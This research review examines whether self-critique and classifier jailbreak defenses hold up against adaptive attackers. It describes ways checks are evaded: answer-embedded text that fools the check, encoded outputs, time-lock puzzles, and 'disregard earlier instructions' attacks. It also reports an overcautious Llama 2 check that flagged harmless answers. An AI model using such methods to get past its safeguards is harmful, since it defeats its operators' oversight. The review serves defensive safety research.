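# Do self-critique jailbreak defenses hold up against adaptive attackers?

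## How self-critique defenses work and what an adaptive attacker knows

A large language model generates text by continuing whatever text it receives. Companies that offer these models as assistants also train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, rewording a request until the model complies. Software finds others by searching for a string of characters to append to the request, or by having a second language model propose and revise attempts. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defenses, also counts disguised requests, such as translations into a rarely used language, and conversations that approach the harmful request over several turns.

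In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, where the user is the victim of a third party who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

Retraining a model against every new jailbreak is slow and expensive, so many defenses add safeguards without changing the model. A self-critique defense prompts a model, without extra training, to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful, or to revise it. Designers hope that a model tricked into writing harmful text will still identify it as harmful when asked. Papers that propose these defenses often report that almost no jailbreaks get through, but it is unclear whether that holds once the attacker knows about the defense.

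### From request to verdict

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) proposed the simplest version. One model, the generator, answers the user's request, but the system holds back the answer for a check. In the check, the system pastes the answer into a fixed question, roughly "is this text harmful?", and sends the question to a model as a fresh query. If the verdict is "no", the user gets the answer; otherwise, a typical system returns a stock refusal. Anyone who can query a model can build this defense, because it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

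*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares three options for what the check reads. A check that reads only the request uses the least compute, because the generator never runs on requests the check blocks, but the attacker's own words go straight into the check's prompt. To handle disguised requests, the check can be told to identify what the user wants before judging whether it is harmful. *SelfDefend* (2024) includes a prompt of this kind alongside one that tests for harm directly.

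A check that reads only the answer doesn't receive the text the attacker typed, and Brown and colleagues thought this might make it harder to attack. But an attacker who can steer the generator still has some influence over the answer. The system also spends computation on answers it then discards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the safeguards Anthropic trains for its models, describes a less obvious problem: attackers got models to phrase harmful answers so that they looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the request.

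Reading the request and the answer together addresses that problem, but it takes the most compute of the options and exposes the check to the attacker's text again. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a system that did this still performed better than an older one that judged requests and answers separately. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the newer system and 13 in 695,000 queries to the older one. That is about half the rate, though a rate based on two vulnerabilities is uncertain.

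The check can also run before the answer is finished. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), the model stops at regular intervals while writing to judge the text so far, which lets the system cut off a harmful answer partway through.

Other defenses rewrite the answer instead of blocking it. In the method that Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) propose in *Break the Breakout*, the model writes a criticism of its answer and then a new answer that takes the criticism into account, and repeats this until the answer is harmless or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The user may end up with something more useful than a refusal. But the model doing the rewriting has the original request in front of it, and may simply obey it again. Kim and colleagues found that most failures arose at exactly this point, sometimes after a perfectly correct criticism. Presenting the request and the answer as structured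 data, so that the model was less likely to treat them as instructions, reduced the problem. (A separately trained scoring model decided which answers needed rewriting in their experiments, so the results are not purely about self-critique.)

Some systems combine several of these steps. *SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first screens the request for harmful intent, then has the model judge its own answer and give a confidence score. It accepts or refuses the clear cases and rewrites the uncertain ones.

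### Prompted checks and trained classifiers

The generator and the check can be the same model, with the same weights run in separate queries. The check sees only the parts of the generator's work that the system pastes into its prompt. In the *SelfDefend* experiments with OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 checked requests to GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 checked requests to GPT-4. Brown and colleagues also paired generators with checks from other model families. Using one model for both jobs is convenient, but an attacker who obtains the generator's weights also has the check's weights.

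A trained safety classifier does a similar job but learns it from labeled examples. For Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), Meta's in-house testers labeled 13,997 requests and answers by type of harm, and the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 2 7B, on three quarters of them. The model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as a score. An operator can choose how strict to be by setting a threshold on the score. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a large collection of ordinary conversations. If a prompted check returns only yes or no, the operator mostly has to adjust its strictness by rewording the question.

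The boundary between prompted checks and fine-tuned language models is not perfectly sharp. Llama Guard is fine-tuned, but it also takes its list of forbidden categories as text, and users can swap in their own. Wang and colleagues group both kinds as "LLM-based". The difference still matters when judging evidence, because a good or bad result for Llama Guard does not necessarily apply to a general-purpose model not trained for the task.

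### Attack success rate as a product

An attack on a system with a check has to succeed twice. Wang and colleagues build this into their definition: a jailbreak succeeds only if the model produces harmful content and the safeguard lets it through. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a harmful answer out of the whole system, is therefore a product:

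attack success rate = P(generator complies) × P(check passes, given that the generator complies)

The probability on the right is the pass rate of the check. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer from the generator for 95 of 100 harmful requests, and the check lets 2% of those answers through. The attack success rate is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, or 1.9%. That figure is correct for this attack, but if the attacker targeted only the generator, nobody has yet tried to raise the check's 2% pass rate.

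Now suppose the attacker also tries to fool the check. Part of the input now has to target the check, so less of it targets the generator, and compliance falls from 0.95 to 0.50. If the pass rate rises to 0.60, the product is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, about sixteen times the earlier figure, even though the attack is much worse at fooling the generator. With compliance at 0.50, any pass rate above 0.038 leaves the attacker better off than before. But if compliance falls to 0.03, the same pass rate of 0.60 gives 0.018, slightly below the earlier 0.019.

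Readers can't see any of this when a paper reports only the product. Brown and colleagues report attack success against the generator alone and against the generator with its check, so dividing the second rate by the first gives the check's pass rate. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), a block replaces the generator's answer, so an experimenter can count the check's refusals separately from the generator's own.

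The condition "given that the generator complies" is easy to overlook. For checks on requests, Wang and colleagues define the pass rate over all malicious requests, including those the generator would have refused. Multiplying that rate by the compliance rate gives the right answer only if the check works equally well on requests the generator refuses and those it answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that it usually does not. Karne sampled eight responses from Gemma-4-31B-IT to each of 647 harmful requests, counted a request as answered if at least one response complied, and ran seven safety monitors on the same requests. At a common threshold, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered.

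Karne's figures for Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, show the size of the error. When requests stated their aim plainly, the model answered 11% of them, and the classifier missed 23% of all such requests. The classifier missed 65% of the requests that the model answered, so about 7% got past both. Multiplying the two overall rates would have given about 2.5%. Karne tested trained monitors, not prompted self-checks, so this is more a warning about measurement than evidence about self-critique.

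For a defense that rewrites, the pass rate is the share of harmful answers that are still harmful after revision. An operator can always reduce the pass rate to zero by blocking everything, so a low attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests or answers that the check blocks.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Many papers test a defense on a fixed attack set, with attacks written or optimized without regard to that defense. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and changes the attack to defeat it. How much this helps depends on the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses both to classify attacks on machine learning, along with the attacker's goals and objectives. Papers on jailbreak defenses differ a good deal in the capabilities and knowledge they assume the attacker has.

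An attacker may only suspect that some check exists, or may know its exact prompt and which model runs it. Knowing what text the check reads is particularly useful, because it determines whether the attacker can put misleading text in the request or has to get the model to include it in the answer.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. Nasr and colleagues define white-box access as complete knowledge of a model, including its weights, internal states and gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. These sometimes include the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and sometimes only the finished text. The difference matters for automated search, since a yes-or-no result doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close. Access can also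 differ within one system, for example when an operator uses a closed model to check an open-weight generator.

An attacker who can tell whether the generator or the check stopped an attempt also knows which of the two to work on next. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker sees every answer the check passes and can always infer its verdict. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously assume that an outsider does not know the wording of the check's stock refusal, and they consider telling it apart from the generator's own refusals a research problem in itself. Brown and colleagues' assumption seems safer for a test, since attackers should soon recognize a stock refusal that recurs word for word.

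An attacker's budget includes computing time, queries and human effort. If each new attempt at a request had an independent 1.9% chance of success, matching the 0.019 in the example above, an attacker would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never get through, but the success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

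Researchers disagree somewhat about how to treat an attacker's budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of defenses for image classifiers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue against artificial limits on computing power, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise grant the attacker ample computing power, and do not regard a defense as secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. Cunningham and colleagues do count the attacker's effort. In their tests, attacks that got answers to every target question took an average of 27 hours to find against the older system, and the only such attack on the system that read requests and answers together took 100 hours. These positions are compatible, because an extra 73 hours may well deter some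 attackers but does not show that no attack exists.

### Why tests assume that the attacker knows the design

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues justify it by arguing that a test result should reflect the strength of the defense, not the limitations of the particular attacker. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. The attacker need not know everything, however. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the probabilities of a defense's random choices, but not which choices it will make on a given input.

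Real attackers may often lack this knowledge, and a company can probably delay them by keeping its check's prompt private. But secrecy is weak protection for self-critique in particular, because the prompt may be a sentence or two of plain English, researchers publish theirs, and an attacker who guesses roughly right can practice on a public model.

Researchers distrust tests without an adaptive attacker in large part because of what happened with image classifiers. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image, and images altered this way are called adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven made gradients useless to the attacker, which stopped the standard attacks but did not remove the weakness. New attacks broke six of the seven completely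 and the other partially. By 2020 nearly all new defenses had been tested against some kind of adaptive attack, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen they studied. They used only known tools but tuned the attack to each defense. A few approaches have held up better, including training on adversarial examples, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and that its protection does not extend to other kinds of attack.

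Gradient-based algorithms attacked image classifiers better than any human could, and they needed little compute. But according to Nasr and colleagues, automated attacks on language models are slow and compute-intensive, and skilled people routinely outperform them. A language model defense that survives an automated adaptive attack may therefore have faced only a weak attacker.

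## Arguments about whether a model can catch what it was tricked into writing

Phute and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, trace many jailbreaks to the fact that a language model writes by continuing text. Once an answer has opened by agreeing to help, the most probable continuation is more help, and this tendency can outweigh the training to refuse. A model checking a finished text has no half-written agreement to continue. It only has to follow a simple instruction and classify the text using the ordinary meaning of "harmful". There is no obvious reason why an input tuned to produce an agreeable opening would also produce the verdict "harmless".

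Brown and colleagues also concluded from their results that the strings that made models comply did not stop the same models from classifying the request as harmful. They consider an attack that defeats both refusal and classification far stronger. A check that reads only the answer doesn't receive the attacker's string unless the generator repeats it.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have looked for a separation between recognizing harm and refusing in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract to get a "direction" that tracks the difference. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction could lead it to treat harmless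 instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing its judgment of harm. If the two are separate, an attack can suppress refusal and leave the model's recognition of harm intact.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal, rewording the request lowered the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and disguising the request as code lowered both. Over the first 32 tokens (words or word fragments) of the answer, the harm signal was present under the persona and rewording attacks and had partly returned under the code attack, but the model had already begun to comply.

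This is encouraging for a check that reads answers, since the model seems to recognize harm again once it has an answer to read. But a model that registers harm internally might still not label the answer harmful, and a direction computed by comparing harmful with harmless texts may partly track their topic or style.

Earlier measurements were less favorable. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) started with 25 kinds of jailbreak and studied the ones that worked on four open models. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks lowered the measured harmfulness of the request. But the size of the drop did not clearly match the success rate, so failure to recognize harm is probably only part of why jailbreaks work.

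### Why the check may share the weakness

If a model fails to recognize harm when it writes an answer, a check with the same weights may fail for the same reason. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), which is mainly about prompt injection, argues that a model checking its own work misses the errors it missed the first time. It also points out that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, and nothing in its architecture keeps them apart. A sentence inside the answer can therefore act as an instruction to the model checking it.

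Shkolnikov compares a model that enforces its own rules with a reference monitor, the component of a secure system that approves every action. A reference monitor has to be tamper-proof, always in use and small enough for people to verify completely, and an instruction in a prompt is none of these. The comparison is slightly unfair to self-critique defenses, which can meet the second requirement by using ordinary code to send every answer to the check. But the check is still neither tamper-proof nor small enough to verify completely.

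Studies of self-correction on reasoning tasks give the shared-weakness argument some support. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) cites earlier findings that models have more trouble detecting their errors than fixing them and tend to justify early mistakes. Zhou tested Qwen3-8B on 100 difficult questions. The model reached 50% accuracy when it reflected on failed attempts in free text, and 38% when it had to choose from a fixed list of error types. It chose a formatting error in 96 of its 100 first diagnoses from that list. The test covered one small model, and the drop in accuracy was only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.059).

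*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results across a wider range of models. A method called Reflexion lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 19 percentage points without external tools and raised it by 3 points with them. But another method, also without external tools, raised accuracy on difficult science questions by 22 points.

How much of this applies to jailbreaks depends on whether harm is easier to recognize than a reasoning error, which it probably is in many cases. A model that gets a math problem wrong may be unable to see why, but a model that refuses the plain version of a request has already shown that it can respond to the harm in it.

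### The composition argument

The shared-weakness argument so far concerns errors the check makes by itself, but an attacker can also try to cause errors. Suppose some text makes the check approve any answer containing it, and the attacker can get the generator to include this text in a harmful answer without making the generator less likely to comply. The check then approves every harmful answer, and the system is exactly as vulnerable as the generator alone. Hiding the attacker's request from the check doesn't help, because the text reaches the check in the generator's answer.

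Neither condition has to hold perfectly. Let q be the probability that the generator gives a harmful answer and includes the text, and let a be the probability that the check approves such an answer. Then:

attack success rate ≥ q × a

The check adds nothing if a is 1 and q is as high as the compliance rate the attacker could get without the check. With lower values, it still provides some protection, but perhaps much less than a test on a fixed attack set would suggest.

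The first condition depends only on the check. An attacker with a copy of the check's model can search for a suitable text in advance and reuse it. Without a copy, the attacker has to search by trial and error or hope that a text found on another model also works on this one. Even a successful text may work only for some answers or for one wording of the check's prompt.

The second condition is more likely to fail when the attacker has the weights. The generator has to follow an extra instruction and reproduce the text accurately while still complying with the harmful request. In tests by Brown and colleagues, it followed the copying instruction in 29% to 97% of attempts, depending on the models and the check's input. Most failures were refusals or answers that would have exceeded the length limit. Generators may well meet this condition more often as models get better at following instructions.

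An operator could make copying harder by having a model summarize the answer before the check reads it. Phute and colleagues suggested summaries to improve accuracy. A summary would also be unlikely to preserve an exact string of odd characters, although it might preserve a misleading statement in plain English. If the check also reads the request, the attacker doesn't need the generator to copy anything, as long as the text meant to fool the check doesn't interfere with the attack on the generator.

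### Formal limits on filtering

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain kinds of checks must fail, however sophisticated they are. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first considers answers that contain computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, such as being malicious, unless all programs have the property or none do. But the theorem assumes idealized machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to systems with bounded inputs and outputs. The theorem also has little bearing on harmful answers in ordinary prose.

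Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for texts of limited length. They assume that:

- the model can apply any reversible encoding that the user describes;
- the user may know how to decode the answer when the check does not;
- an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can decode it.

For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some encoding turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A check that reads only the answer therefore can't distinguish an innocent use of the permitted text from a coded message, and to be consistent it must forbid that text too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a consistent check must either forbid everything or permit everything.

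This result applies even to a check as capable as the generator, because a check that sees only the output doesn't know how it was encoded. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover a check that also reads the request, which describes the encoding. Keeping the attacker's text away from the check, which looked like an advantage earlier, therefore also withholds the information needed to decode the output.

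This standard of proof requires certainty about every possible text, though, and an operator who wants to stop most harmful answers doesn't need that. The attacker also needs a model that encodes accurately, and Glukhov and colleagues thought that models in 2023 often couldn't do so without tools such as a code interpreter.

They describe another limit that applies even to a very capable check that reads everything in a conversation. A user can request harmless components in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. The user has to know how the parts fit together, but may be able to learn that from the model too.

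Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, derive limits from cryptography. Their main theorem concerns filters that read requests and run much faster than the model they protect. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but others can solve only through a long series of steps. In the version they use, the creator chooses two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is:

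r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who doesn't know p and q has to square r about t times in a row, and cryptographers assume that parallel computing can't shorten this. The creator knows p and q, and can finish in far fewer steps by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). An attacker can therefore encrypt a harmful request with the solution and hide the result in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model that runs for t steps can recover the request and obey it, but a filter that has to stop much sooner can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

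The theorem shows that a model with this weakness could exist. Ball, Gluch and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but say that cryptographic weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. That history is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that any particular model can be attacked this way.

The main theorem does not apply to a check that is as capable as the generator and has comparable computing time, because that check can solve the puzzle too. Even with the same weights, a check that returns one word does much less computation than a generator that writes a thousand, unless the operator lets the check reason first.

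Ball, Gluch and colleagues also ask why anyone with such a capable filter would keep the untrusted model, and how they would align the filter. One possible answer to the first question is the separate-task argument, that the same model may be more reliable as a judge than as a writer. The second question is harder to answer for self-critique, because the check has the same training as the model that just failed.

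Two further theorems cover more powerful request filters and rest on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but in both, the model cooperates with the attacker. For example, if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter without the key can detect the hidden request in any practical amount of time. A check that uses the generator's own weights would have the key, but a model built to help attackers could hardly be trusted to run the check.

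Ball, Gluch and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read both the request and the answer, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. For this result, they assume a malicious model and a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They note that an answer filter would be trivial to build if harm were easy to judge. Jailbreak tests mostly use requests that are plainly harmful, so this theorem has little direct bearing on them. The researchers conclude that no filter outside a model's architecture and weights can make it safe, but their theorems do not establish this for jailbreaks of a model that nobody designed to be malicious.

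### From an accurate critique to a safe answer

A defense that blocks answers needs only a correct verdict. A defense that rewrites them also needs the model to act on the verdict. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, treat self-correction as learning from examples in the prompt. Each example contains a query x, an answer y and a score from the critique. In their simplified setting, the correct answer is a linear function of x, and better answers have smaller squared errors. When the critique scores answer y₁ above y₂, they use a standard formula for preferences, the Bradley–Terry model:

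P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²)]

Here W is the current estimate of the linear function. Changing W to increase this probability moves the prediction Wx closer to y₁ relative to y₂. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, can have weights that let it carry out such a step while processing the prompt, without retraining. The critique plays the role of labels in ordinary training, so a wrong score pushes the next answer in the wrong direction.

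The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that real language models have them. The experiments do suggest that the critique matters. In small transformers trained on the simplified task, errors grew as the researchers replaced more of the scores with random numbers. The accuracy of Vicuna-7B, an open model, on questions about social bias rose almost linearly with the share of correct critiques. But a model with 1.8 billion parameters did not improve even with accurate critiques.

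The jailbreak experiments of Wang, Wu and colleagues, like those of Kim and colleagues, show that an accurate critique may not be enough. The models judged their own answers correctly nearly every time, which supports the separate-task argument. Yet one attack, which told the model to disregard earlier instructions, still succeeded against Vicuna 88% of the time, compared with 91% without a defense. The system repeated the original request before asking for a new answer, so it repeated the attack too. When the system instead asked the model to refine its earlier answer, the rate fell to 29%. Blocking the answers that the model judged harmful would presumably have stopped most of the attacks.

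### What the two cases predict

The separate-task and shared-weakness arguments both predict that a check will catch most answers from attacks that only suppress the generator's refusal, so a near-zero success rate for these attacks is little evidence for one argument over the other.

Attacks aimed at the self-critique check are more informative. If judging and writing are largely separate abilities, an attack that has to defeat both should do worse at each, and its success rate should stay well below the rate against the undefended generator. The rate should climb back toward the undefended level if the two abilities share a weakness, or if the generator can easily be made to output text that fools the check.

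Experimenters can also test these views by changing the model that runs the check. On the shared-weakness view, the generator's own model should miss more of the generator's harmful answers than an equally capable model from another family. It should also do worse against attacks that hide the harm from the generator, like the code disguises that Chua and colleagues studied, than against attacks that only suppress refusal. The separate-task argument gives no reason to expect a large difference in either comparison. The checking models need to be equally capable because a stronger model may simply be a better judge.

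The composition argument predicts that if a check reads only answers, a generator that follows instructions more reliably could make the whole system less safe, because it would also copy the attacker's text more reliably. If the encoding problem that Glukhov and colleagues describe matters in practice, encoded answers should get past an answer-only check far more often than past an equally capable check that also reads the request.

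## Tests against fixed sets of attacks

Much of the evidence for self-critique comes from running existing jailbreaks against a system that uses it and counting how many still work. Any that get through set a minimum for the system's vulnerability, because an attacker who knows the defense can reuse them. If almost none get through, the defense probably gives real protection against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet and give up when they fail, but this is much weaker evidence that it would stop an adaptive attacker.

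Experimenters can also run harmless requests through the same system to see what problems the check causes for ordinary users. This doesn't require an adaptive attacker, though not every study did it.

### One question about the finished answer

In 2023, Phute and colleagues tested their yes-or-no question on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model and had both models check all of them. To get the harmful answers, they modified requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, until the models complied. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in detail when a request was framed as fictional or well-meaning. Llama 2 sometimes sounded compliant without writing anything harmful, so the researchers picked out its explicitly harmful answers by hand.

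They also varied whether the question came before or after the text. The detection rates here are for the question placed after the text:

| Model running the check | Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught | False positive rate, question first | False positive rate, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 42% | 9% |
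| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 38% |

Moving the question to the end barely changed detection, which had been 96% for both models on their own answers, but it greatly reduced Llama 2's false positives. With the question first, Llama 2 had even flagged an answer about how to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 became overcautious when told to look for harm before reading the answer.

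A false positive rate of 9% is still high for a product. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were harmful, Llama 2's check would block 98 of them and about 9,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of the answers it blocked would be harmless. GPT-3.5 had no false positives, but the test included only 100 harmless answers.

Each model missed one of its own 50 harmful answers and none of the other model's. Under the shared-weakness argument, we would expect a difference in this direction, but one missed answer per model is far too little evidence to support the argument. Llama 2 caught all of GPT-3.5's harmful answers, but this is less impressive because it also flagged 38% of the harmless ones.

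Phute and colleagues say their check reduces the attack success rate to "virtually 0". They measured the check's pass rate, the share of harmful answers that got past it, which was about 2% on answers they had selected. The attack success rate can't exceed the pass rate, so their claim would follow if the selected answers were typical of what attacks produce. For Llama 2, the selected answers were probably easier to catch than typical ones, because the researchers kept only explicitly harmful text. The sample is also small, and one miss in 50 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

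The range of attacks was narrow too. Phute and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known attack that uses gradients to find a string to append to the request, but the optimization was unstable and never produced a working attack, so all the harmful answers came from prompts written by people. They also sorted the verdicts into "yes" and "no" by hand, because Llama 2 sometimes ignored the required format. A deployed system would need a rule for unclear verdicts, and that rule would affect the pass rate and the false positive rate.

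The experiment was still reasonable for 2023. It established that a general-purpose model could recognize blatantly harmful text with no training for the task, which was not obvious. But it didn't test a complete system under attack, and it left open how well the method would hold up when attacks were aimed at the question itself, which researchers tested later.

### Asking for a critique and a new answer

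Results for defenses that rewrite answers vary much more from model to model. In *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Gallego (2024) combined AdvBench requests with jailbreak prompts that other researchers had gathered from internet forums, and ran them on two open models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Each model answered, criticized its answer, and used the criticism to rewrite it. Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's trained classifier, scored the final answers.

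Self-critique reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 10% for Mixtral, but only from 91% to 79% for Mistral-7B. The remaining rate was roughly 14% of the original for Mixtral and 87% for Mistral-7B. The prompts and attacks were the same, so the difference must come from the models. This fits the finding of Wang, Wu and colleagues that a very small model did not improve even with accurate critiques, although two models are not enough to establish a trend with size.

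To test whether better critiques would help, Gallego then replaced the critic with Prometheus, a family of models fine-tuned from the Mistral models to grade answers. The attack success rate fell to 54% for Mistral-7B and 4% for Mixtral. Poor critiques were therefore only part of Mistral-7B's problem. One reason attacks still worked may be that the original jailbreak prompt was still in the context during the rewriting, a problem that Kim and colleagues addressed with structured data.

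Gallego's best results came from averaging the weights of the original model and the critic:

θ_merged = 0.5 × θ_original + 0.5 × θ_critic

When the merged model answered, criticized and rewrote its answer, the attack success rate was 21% for the Mistral-7B version and 0% for the Mixtral version. Without the critique step, the rates were 88% and 79%, and the original Mixtral's rate was lower, at 70%. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the critique and rewriting, not the merging. Because the critic had specialized training, though, these results are stronger evidence for the value of a better judge than for what an ordinary model can do by prompt alone.

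Gallego does not report how often the procedure damages harmless answers. This matters because the critique prompt tells the model to explain how the answer is harmful without first asking whether it is. The study does compare the merged and original models on general benchmarks, where merging did not lower scores, but this comparison does not test the rewriting.

Another experiment suggests how much a result can depend on the attack set. Gallego fine-tuned Mistral-7B on its own rewritten answers so that it would no longer need the critique step. The attack success rate was 2% with jailbreak prompts that had appeared in training, 6% with prompts that had not, and 10% with a different kind of attack. All three rates are low, but the rate tripled on new prompts even though nobody had designed them to attack this model.

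Kim and colleagues report far better results on models as small as Mistral-7B. They assembled 619 jailbreak prompts from earlier papers, an online community and automated search, and generated 2,623 answers per model. One round of critique and rewriting cut the attack success rate from 79.7% to 5.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 74.1% to 2.0% for Starling-7B, two open models with little safety training. Presenting the request and the answer as structured data lowered the rates to 1.8% and 0.5%. With up to ten rounds, they fell to 0.1% and 0.2%. Three other defenses that need no training, such as adding a reminder to behave safely, left rates of 48% to 64%.

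Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so model size alone does not explain the difference from Gallego's result. Kim and colleagues gave the model much more help. They first used a separate scoring model to pick out the harmful answers, wrote the opening words of each critique to state that the answer had a problem, and told the model to start the new answer with a refusal. They added the opening words because the models otherwise tended to judge whether an answer had followed the user's prompt and to overlook the harm in it.

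That observation counts against the separate-task argument, at least for small models with little safety training. A model that doesn't point out unprompted that an answer is harmful can still repair it when told. The experiment is good evidence that the models can repair answers, but hardly any evidence that they can detect harm.

The scoring model also makes the measurement less reliable, because it determined both when to stop rewriting and whether the attack had succeeded. If it misclassified a harmful answer as harmless, the system stopped rewriting and the experiment counted the attack as a failure. The scoring model classified about 96% of a standard test set correctly, which is not accurate enough to support a reported attack success rate as precise as 0.1%. The researchers also cut answers off at 128 tokens, which would hide any harmful material that came later. The large drop in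 attack success from around 75% or 80% is probably real, but the differences between the lowest rates may not be.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the helpfulness of Starling's rewritten answers with Llama 2's, a model with much more safety training. GPT-4 rated Starling's answer as good or better in nearly 78% of cases. Three human raters also compared answers from the two models, but they agreed so rarely that the researchers considered their ratings unreliable. All the answers were responses to jailbreak prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how the defense affects answers to ordinary requests.

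### Several checks in sequence

Zhao and colleagues tested SafeBehavior, their three-step system, against five published attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. One attack, GCG, is the gradient-based search that Phute and colleagues had been unable to reproduce. Another, Papillon, automatically mutates prompts and keeps the ones that work. The remaining three wrap the request in prepared text. The researchers ran the same attacks against the yes-or-no question of Phute and colleagues, which makes this a useful second test of that defense. The attack success rates were:

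| Attack | Qwen, no defense | Qwen, yes-or-no question | Qwen, SafeBehavior | Mistral, no defense | Mistral, yes-or-no question | Mistral, SafeBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Papillon | 34% | 8% | 5% | 24% | 28% | 8% |
| IFSJ | 50% | 16% | 0% | 74% | 22% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 74% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| PPPI | 84% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 20% | 0% |

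The yes-or-no question still stopped most of the attacks, but it did worse than in the original experiment. With Mistral as the judge, about 30% of IFSJ attacks and 32% of PPPI attacks got past it, compared with 2% of the answers that Phute and colleagues had collected. Nobody designed these attacks to fool the question, but they may produce less blatant answers than the hand-picked ones, or Mistral may be a weaker judge.

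Papillon's success rate on Mistral was higher with the check (28%) than without it (24%). The check can only block answers, so it cannot help an attack succeed, and the gap presumably comes from random variation or scoring errors. Other differences of a few points in the table, such as the one on Qwen between SafeBehavior (5%) and the simple question (8%), may have the same causes.

Averages over a fixed set can also make a defense look stronger than it is. The yes-or-no question let through 14% of attacks on Mistral on average, but an attacker who used only the most successful of the five would have succeeded 28% of the time. The average also depends heavily on which attacks the experimenter includes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, ran 19 attacks on an undefended Vicuna-7B and got success rates from 11% to 78%. They also tested 29 defenses on the same model, including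 the one by Phute and colleagues, and found that protection against some attacks often did not extend to others.

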